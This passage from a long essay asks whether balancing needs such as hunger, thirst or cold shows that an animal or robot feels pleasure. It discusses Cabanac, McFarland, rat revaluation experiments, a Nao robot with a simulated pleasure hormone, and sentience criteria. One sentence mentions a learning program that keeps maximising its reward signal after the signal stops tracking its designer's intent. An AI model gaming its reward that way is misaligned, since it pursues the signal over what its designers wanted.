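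Bullock (2008), in *Do roboticists dream of intelligent sheep?*, says that in the book's final sentences McFarland attributes our reluctance to accept robot minds to an "alienist" chauvinism, which will fade as we come to see robots and some animals as "us" rather than "them". This may be a good prediction about people, but treating a robot as one of us would not tell us whether it felt anything when it left its work to recharge.

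### How different are the two models?

In his review, Dennett asks whether the hedonic and automaton views are as distinct as they appear. He notes that Cabanac's subjects, unlike animals, could say why they acted, but that McFarland still allowed for a subliminal process in place of the conscious motive. If such a process can produce the same behavior, then the choices of people who sincerely say they acted for pleasure might be automatic.

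In a robot, at least, the difference between an explicit and an implicit quantity is real, and an engineer could find it by inspecting the machine. One household robot might calculate and store a total utility for each job, then pick the job with the largest total. Another might have a circuit for each job, with each circuit inhibiting the others, like the two nerve cells in Ludlow's network. The most strongly driven circuit would then win without any total existing.

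But this difference is separate from the one between feeling and not feeling. The first robot has a physical token for each total, and another part of its program uses these tokens. It therefore comes close to McFarland's idea of an explicit quantity, yet nobody would say that it enjoys washing dishes just because it stores a large number for that job. The reverse also seems possible. People at a desk shift in their chairs all day, and they may feel each twinge that makes them move without comparing the total comfort of two positions. McFarland's hedonic model assumes that the quantity is explicit and felt, and his automaton model assumes that it is implicit and apparently unfelt, so neither model covers these mixed cases.

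Cabanac's own theory looks like a mixed case. In his example, a man at work takes a break at the right time without knowing anything about his body temperature or blood glucose. The man only has to attend to his sensations and maximize their sum, but Cabanac describes this summation as "hardly conscious". If so, the man feels tired and hot but doesn't feel the total that determines when he stops. Someone who holds the automaton model could accept almost all of this, and would disagree only about whether the tiredness and heat must be felt to contribute to the sum.

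Cabanac also mentions that animals can acquire an aversion to a food while asleep or under anaesthesia, which he cites as evidence that adapting behaviour to biological goals takes no high level of thought. This also creates a difficulty for him, because an anaesthetized animal presumably feels no displeasure while its brain is attaching a negative value to the food. The animal may feel displeasure later, when it wakes up and tastes the food again, but then at least one step in valuing the food took place without any feeling.

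So Dennett's doubt is largely justified. The two models describe different mechanisms, and one could in principle find out which of them a brain uses. But finding an explicit total in the brain would not show that the animal felt it, and an animal without one might still feel something.

### What Cabanac's defenders can reply

The human ratings are still a problem for anyone who wants to leave pleasure out altogether. Cabanac measured people's pleasure in one session and used it to predict their behaviour in another, so he was not simply calling whatever they chose pleasant. His physical measurements could not predict that behaviour. A supporter of the automaton model must therefore assume that another brain signal carries the same information as the ratings. Cabanac's defenders can ask why we should believe in this unmeasured signal when people already tell us what they are responding to.

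One answer is that Cabanac's model also needs such a signal, since something in the brain has to produce the ratings. If pleasure is that signal, then pleasure guides the choice and the choice is also automatic, so the two models no longer conflict. If pleasure and the signal are different things, the ratings can't show which one determines the choice. The ratings do rule out a cruder automaton model, in which skin temperature alone drives people out of the chamber and their feelings play no part.

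*Pleasure and Desire*, a recent philosophical account, could help Cabanac argue that pleasure is the common currency. It treats pleasure and displeasure as representations that carry information about what is good or bad for an organism, and uses this information to explain their role in decisions and learning. On this view, pleasure would be the token that McFarland asked for, and the brain would use it to make decisions. However, if pleasure influences decisions because of the information it carries, we need a further argument to show that an unfelt signal with the same information couldn't do as well.

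Defenders can also point to trade-offs too new for natural selection to have shaped. Selection could have tuned the human body to balance cold against fatigue, but not cold against a video game. Cabanac compares pleasure to a calculator's multiplication function, which removes the need to store the answer to every possible multiplication. Similarly, an animal that can compare pleasures doesn't need a separate inborn response for every situation. Farnsworth (2023) proposes testing a related theory about pain by giving animals trade-offs that involve unfamiliar experiences, for which automatic responses might be inappropriate.

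This is a good argument against a collection of fixed reflexes, but McFarland's automaton can be more flexible than that. The cue–deficit rule gives an answer for any combination of deficits and cues. An animal that can learn could place something new on the same scale, as Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents did when they learned to value a warming response to a cue. Their agents used a single number for reward, and the calculation did not require them to feel it. An animal that handles a new trade-off well must have a flexible way to compare options, but this could be pleasure or a number like theirs.

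Some researchers who agree with Cabanac that feelings motivate animals doubt that all feelings fall on a single scale. Fraser and Duncan (1998), in *'Pleasures', 'Pains' and Animal Welfare*, suggest that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved separately. Unpleasant feelings such as thirst and fear make an animal act when it urgently needs to. Pleasant ones such as the enjoyment of play encourage it to do something useful when doing so takes little effort or risk, for example because no predator is near. The iguanas' trips for lettuce fit the second description well, since they didn't need the lettuce and went for it less as the trip became colder.

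If Fraser and Duncan are right, adding up pleasure and displeasure can hide suffering. An animal with 8 units of pleasure and 5 of displeasure has the same sum as one with 3 units of pleasure and no displeasure, but only the first is suffering. Both feelings could still influence the same choice, because the animal can only do one thing at a time. But the rule that weighs them would not have to be a feeling itself, which fits Cabanac's "hardly conscious" summation rather well.

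Fraser and Duncan describe the view that feelings help to cause behaviour in higher vertebrates as a stance for interpreting observations, and acknowledge that it is "not ultimately testable or refutable". Cabanac claimed more, presenting the maximization of pleasure as a general law supported by experiments. That claim is partly testable in people, because the players' ratings could have failed to predict when they left the chamber. In animals, however, he measured pleasure only by choice behaviour, so a rat maximizes pleasure by definition whether it runs into the cold for tasty food or stays in the shelter.

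## What a trade-off can show about experience

Like Cabanac, some biologists and neuroscientists argue that animals need a common currency, but they use the term for different things. It can mean a measure in a biologist's calculations, a value that the animal's nervous system represents, or something the animal feels.

In "The common currency for behavioral decisions" (1986), John McNamara and Alasdair Houston compared actions by the biologist's measure, their effect on fitness, meaning the reproductive success that an animal in its present state can still expect. This puts hunger, thirst and the risk of predation on one scale. Suppose a dove can expect 3.00 more offspring if it goes to drink now and 2.98 if it keeps eating. Continuing to eat would then reduce its expected offspring by 0.02. If a hawk near the pond lowers the first figure to 2.95, the dove should keep eating.

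The dove can't make this comparison itself. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) point out in *The value of consciousness* that no organism can work out its own fitness, because fitness depends on things it can't observe, such as the size of the next generation's gene pool.

A represented value is a physical state inside the animal, such as the firing rate of some nerve cells, that stands for how much an option is worth and helps determine the choice. An experiential currency consists of pleasure and displeasure that the animal feels. McNamara and Houston's measure could correctly describe a dove that has neither.

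### From good trade-offs to feeling

It is tempting to go straight from "it balances its needs well" to "it must feel them". Spelled out, the argument has several steps:

1. The animal trades off its needs well.
2. Its choices therefore minimize some quantity, such as a cost.
3. The animal therefore represents that quantity and chooses by comparing its values.
4. The animal therefore feels that quantity.

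If an animal's choices are consistent, a biologist can describe them as minimizing a quantity, by numbering the options so that the animal always takes the one with the lowest number. This fails if the choices are circular, for example if the animal prefers grain to water, water to shade and shade to grain. The numbers only summarize the choices, and a biologist could assign them to *Stentor* as easily as to a dove. If the animal also trades off well, its choices suit its surroundings, but that still doesn't show how it makes them.

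A trade-off doesn't imply that the animal represents a quantity. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives the example of sea slugs that eat almost anything. They would eat their own eggs, but while laying them they release a hormone that inhibits eating. Because laying suppresses eating, nothing in the slug needs to represent what the eggs are worth, even though an observer might conclude that it values them very little as food.

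It is also unclear which quantity an animal would represent. Two different pairs of curves for water and effort give identical predictions of how many trials Reinagel's rats will do at each reward size, so we can't determine from trial counts which pair a rat represents, if either.

An agent that follows the cue–deficit rule does slightly more internal processing than the slug needs. It calculates two products on the same scale and does the activity with the larger one. These products have a few of the features of a represented value, since they rise with the agent's needs and opportunities and the agent uses them to choose. But they leave out the hawk, the length of the walk and the state the agent will be in afterwards. Each product represents how strongly the agent should favour an activity now, whereas a good sequence of choices minimizes the total cost over time.

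### When it pays to represent values

Spurrett nevertheless gives good reasons to expect represented values in many animals. He calls these values preferences, and his argument starts from how hard it is to choose well when actions differ in several ways at once. For example, a trip to the pond takes time and energy and exposes the animal to predators, but it may provide a chance to mate as well as water.

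The body's own signals can be ambiguous too. For example, artificial sweeteners trigger receptors for sugar. The brain also has to combine signals from unevenly spread receptors to judge whether a person is too cold. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one and the cheeks have about four, but the lips have almost no cold receptors.

An animal could handle some of this with a fixed order of priorities, such as fleeing before eating, and eating before resting. This takes little computation, but it prevents trade-offs. At the faintest sign of a predator, the animal would abandon a meal that could save it from starvation. If it had an internal state for the value of each available action, and these states changed with its needs and surroundings, it could accept a little danger for a lot of food.

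The scale has to be abstract rather than a measure like calories, because the animal may be shorter of water or time than of energy. Spurrett, citing McFarland and Bösser, makes the same point about grocery shoppers, who are more likely to be short of time than of money unless they are poor.

He expects natural selection to favour represented values when an animal can use the same muscles for several purposes, when no simple cue reliably indicates the best action, and when the benefits of the extra machinery outweigh its drawbacks. A car's airbag has only one use, so its trigger doesn't need to compare values. An animal can also use detailed values for some choices and cruder methods for others. A forager might compare many kinds of food but flee whenever danger passes a threshold. Hunger could raise that threshold, so the fact that hungry animals often accept more danger than full ones doesn't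 show that one scale covers everything they do.

Brain recordings are better evidence. Spurrett describes experiments by Platt and Glimcher, who trained monkeys to choose between targets by looking at one, and rewarded them with juice. Before a monkey moved its eyes, activity in the nerve cells for each movement varied with the juice the monkey could expect from that movement. Later work found that such cells also reflected the value of social rewards. These values are therefore present in the monkey as well as in the experimenter's description of it.

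None of this requires feeling. Preferences in Spurrett's sense are states of an agent's machinery that needn't be conscious, and he thinks some insects plausibly have them. So even a strong case that an agent represents value needs a further premise to show that the agent feels it.

### Why a rat has to taste food while hungry

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine supply a premise of the right kind. Their hedonic interface theory holds that the function of felt pleasure is to convey the body's needs to the part of the mind that pursues goals. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, quotes their description of conscious feeling as a "motivational interface" that connects an animal's thinking side with its reflexes.

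The theory grew out of a surprising result in rats that Balleine published in 1992, which Paul and Mendl (2018) describe in *Animal emotion*. Balleine trained rats that weren't hungry to press a lever for a food they had never had before, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested how much all the rats pressed when no food came. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had already eaten the new food while hungry.

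Garson describes another experiment in which experimenters made rats ill a few hours after the rats drank sugar water. The rats still went after sugar water the next time, but once they tasted it, they became nauseous and quickly lost interest.

Dickinson and Balleine explain this with two systems of control. One controls reflexes and simple learned responses, which change as soon as the body's needs change. The other controls goal-directed action, which depends on a stored value for each outcome. That value changes only when the animal encounters the outcome again and finds it pleasant or unpleasant. On this theory, the rat has to enjoy the pellets while hungry before it can know that they are worth more when it is hungry.

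Such an indirect connection can be useful, although it seems wasteful. *Interface Problems and the Role of Experience* gives the example of chemotherapy, which people can choose because of what they have learned, even though it appears harmful. They could not make this choice if bodily reactions directly controlled all their actions.

This is the best argument from trade-offs to feeling, because it gives feeling a possible function in animals. But the evidence for it is narrow, since according to Paul and Mendl, nobody had replicated the revaluation experiments in any animal other than rats as of 2018.

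### Could an unfelt signal do the same work?

A simple program can reproduce Balleine's result. Suppose it stores a value of 2 for pellets, because the body sent a signal of 2 when the rat ate them on a full stomach. Hunger alone doesn't change the stored value, so the rat presses at the old rate. If the rat then eats a pellet while hungry, the body sends a signal of 8, the stored value becomes 8, and the rat presses more. The experiment shows that the information arrives through contact with the food, but not that the signal is a feeling.

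Pleasure may also not be the only signal of a food's value. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* discusses what happens when animals learn that a new taste comes with good or bad nutrition. The taste becomes more or less pleasant, but this change is small compared with the change in how much the animals want the food. Researchers had expected the learning to work entirely by changing how pleasant the taste was. Even a change in liking might not be a change in feeling, since *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* distinguishes conscious liking from basic "liking" reactions that may be unconscious.

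Garson mentions a related possibility in defending his own view that pleasure reinforces our desires. One brain signal might cause both the pleasure and the reinforcement, without the pleasure itself reinforcing anything. An animal could then feel pleasure every time it revalued a food, even though the revaluation would work just as well without the feeling.

Dickinson and Balleine can make their case without proving that an unfelt signal is impossible, though. Gills and lungs can both take in oxygen, but we would still expect a newly discovered mammal to have lungs. Similarly, if feelings do this job in people, and rats inherited much the same mechanisms, rats probably have the feelings too. This argument is reasonable, but it relies largely on the ancestry that rats share with us, so it doesn't support the idea that a robot making the same trade-off would feel anything.

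Moncoucy and colleagues defend a broader version of the premise. They think feelings evolved as an approximate guide to what is good or bad for an organism, and that access to this guide made flexible trade-offs possible. One of their examples is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people can tell where they are injured but don't care. These people don't ask for a painful stimulus to stop or try to protect themselves from it, even when it could do lasting damage.

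This shows that detecting an injury is not enough to make someone avoid it. But the brain damage that causes asymbolia presumably disrupts signals in the brain as well as the unpleasantness, so we can't tell which of the two used to guide the behaviour. Moncoucy and colleagues also cite experiments by Skora and colleagues, which suggest that without awareness people can't learn which actions bring rewards. But people in those experiments had to learn from the shape of a stimulus, which may require awareness of the shape without requiring the reward to feel good.

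Their main argument is that people come to seek feelings for their own sake. Someone who parachutes off a cliff wants the thrill, and it would be odd to explain the jump without mentioning how it feels. The argument works well for people, who can say what they wanted, but it is weaker for trade-offs in general, since a learning program can also maximize its reward signal after the signal has stopped tracking what the designer wanted.

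Moncoucy and colleagues concede that unconscious systems could in principle make the same trade-offs. They regard this as only a logical possibility that would require a different evolutionary history or an imaginary creature that behaves like us without feeling anything. But they also say there is nothing it is like to be an algorithm. If so, any robot that balances two needs is an actual example of an unfelt trade-off, although a much simpler one than most of those they have in mind.

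### A Nao robot with a pleasure hormone

Lewis and Cañamero built such a robot, the Nao whose motivation for food or drink was deficit × (1 + *a* × cue). The cue was the apparent size of the largest matching ball in view. The weight given to cues, *a*, stayed fixed in some runs and depended on a simulated pleasure hormone in others.

Every half second, the program checked whether either deficit had begun to fall faster or rise more slowly. If so, it released hormone in proportion to the improvement. A bite that cut a deficit by 10 units released about 16 units of hormone. The hormone level then fell towards a background level of 10, with the excess halving every 3.3 seconds. The weight *a* was one hundredth of the hormone level, so it was normally 0.1 and rose to about 0.26 after a single bite.

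Suppose the robot has a thirst of 50, no drink in view and a food ball with a cue of 10 in front of it. With *a* at 0.1, its motivation to eat is twice its hunger, so it leaves when its hunger falls below 25. With *a* at 0.26, its motivation to eat is 3.6 times its hunger, so it stays until its hunger falls below 14. The hormone makes the robot more persistent once it has started to eat. Ten seconds after it leaves, most of the extra hormone has gone, so another food ball is hardly more likely to distract it than before.

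Lewis and Cañamero first tested the robot in an open arena, two metres square, with four balls of each colour in easy view on the walls. They then put a box in the middle and moved all the food to one area and all the drink to another. They ran each setting ten times in each arena, for six minutes or until the robot died.

Their measure of discomfort combines the two deficits in a way that gives more weight to the larger one:

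discomfort = 100 − √((100 − hunger) × (100 − thirst))

It reaches 100 only when the robot is dead. Two deficits of 30 give a discomfort of 30, whereas deficits of 5 and 55, which have the same average, give almost 35.

| Weight given to cues | Mean discomfort, open arena | Mean discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in ten runs, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
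| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| Set by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robot died in the open arena, where a higher fixed weight was better. In the divided arena, the robot with the lowest weight left each resource too soon, and both its deficits climbed. The robot with the highest weight had the lowest average discomfort but died more often than the one with the medium weight. It spent more time on the lesser of its two needs, which let the greater need come closer to the fatal limit.

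There were five deaths with the hormone and two with the medium weight. This is weak evidence that the hormone was worse, since two equally good settings would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Lewis and Cañamero note that they hadn't tuned the hormone for performance. They see flexibility as its advantage, because a designer can set persistence through the amount released and distractibility through the background level, whereas changing a fixed weight raises or lowers both together.

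In a third experiment, they made drink scarce, with two green balls for drink and six red ones for food. In some runs, the robot also released an extra 40 units of hormone when it ate, or when it drank, regardless of how much this reduced its deficits. They compare this to something tasting good. Four robots in ten died without the extra hormone, one in ten died with extra hormone for the scarce drink, and three in ten died with extra hormone for the plentiful food.

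Average discomfort fell from 57.6 to 50.1 when drinking released the extra hormone, and to 52.2 when eating did. Lewis and Cañamero hadn't expected the second result. They attribute it to the robot eating for longer, which made it thirstier relative to its hunger. When it found a drink, thirst remained its more pressing need for longer, and it drank more too.

These results show that a signal for "this is going well" can help a robot survive by making it continue what it is doing, but not that the robot feels the signal. The hormone's effect on *a* explains every change in behaviour, and the results would be the same if the programmers had called the variable "stickiness". Lewis and Cañamero present the hormone as an abstract model of how pleasure changes perception.

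The hormone isn't a common currency in Cabanac's sense either. The robot compares its motivations to eat and to drink, and the hormone only changes how much cues contribute to them. The robot never seeks the hormone or chooses an action because it expects that action to release more. If the robot drank steadily through a straw instead of taking bites, it would release hormone only when it started, although its thirst would keep falling.

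### If feeling is a matter of function

A functionalist would object to the question of whether the hormone is "really" felt. Functionalists hold that a state is a pleasure because of the role it plays, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, if a state in a robot played the whole role that pleasure plays in us, it would be pleasure, and there would be no further fact about whether the robot really felt it.

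This is a strong reply, but the Nao's hormone plays very little of that role. Human pleasure affects what we remember, look forward to, seek out and tell other people about. The hormone changes one multiplier for a few seconds, and the robot learns nothing from it. Moncoucy and colleagues, who want to explain feeling in terms of the systems that use it, list several abilities as probably necessary for consciousness, including keeping information in working memory, reassessing it, and making it available throughout the system to direct attention. A functionalist who accepts this list can deny that the Nao feels pleasure and still accept that some other machine could.

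A signal can easily do one of pleasure's jobs, such as keeping a robot at its food, without being felt. Functionalists hold that a signal that did all of pleasure's jobs would have to be felt, while those who reject functionalism say the feeling could still be missing. Experiments on trade-offs can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same choices.

### Trade-offs in assessments of sentience

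Researchers use trade-offs as one kind of evidence when judging whether an animal is sentient, meaning that it can have feelings such as pain. In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government, using motivational trade-offs as one of their eight criteria. An animal meets this criterion if it weighs a harm or threat against a reward and adjusts its behaviour flexibly.

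In a well-known experiment, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs left less-preferred kinds of shell more readily. A fixed reflex to the shock would not depend on the shell, so shock and shell must affect the same decision. But a crab could do this just by having a higher threshold for leaving a better shell. Birch and colleagues therefore consider trade-offs alongside other evidence, such as whether the animal has pain receptors connected to brain regions that integrate information and whether it seeks out painkillers when injured.

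A trade-off is better evidence of experience in a crab than in a robot. We don't know exactly how a crab weighs avoiding a shock against keeping its shell, and its mechanism may have more in common with ours than its behaviour alone shows. In the Nao robot, we can read the equation that produces the trade-off. An engineer can also add a trade-off to a robot with one line of code, so we can infer little about the rest of the machine from finding one.

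*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, includes a similar criterion. The report derives fourteen indicators for assessing AI systems from scientific theories of consciousness. The agency indicator is learning from feedback and selecting outputs to pursue goals, especially where this involves responding flexibly to competing goals.

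Butlin, Long and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, and argue that a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate. They don't claim that agency is enough. Their later journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), keeps the method of deriving indicators from theories and using them to adjust the estimated probability that a system is conscious.

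A robot that runs McFarland and Spier's cue–deficit rule would meet only part of the agency indicator. It has competing goals and responds to them flexibly as its deficits and cues change. But the rule is fixed, so the robot doesn't learn from the results of its choices. The Nao also fails the learning requirement, because the hormone's effect disappears within seconds.

Some of the other robots come closer to meeting the indicator. The Brussels robots adjusted how hard they worked to the energy they had found in the previous round, which is a very limited kind of learning from feedback. Birk's robot used its energy level to learn both to avoid obstacles and to recharge. An agent built on Keramati and Gutkin's equations could learn to balance several bodily needs and would probably meet the indicator in full. It could do so with a single number as its reward and without the working memory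 or shared access to information that other indicators require.
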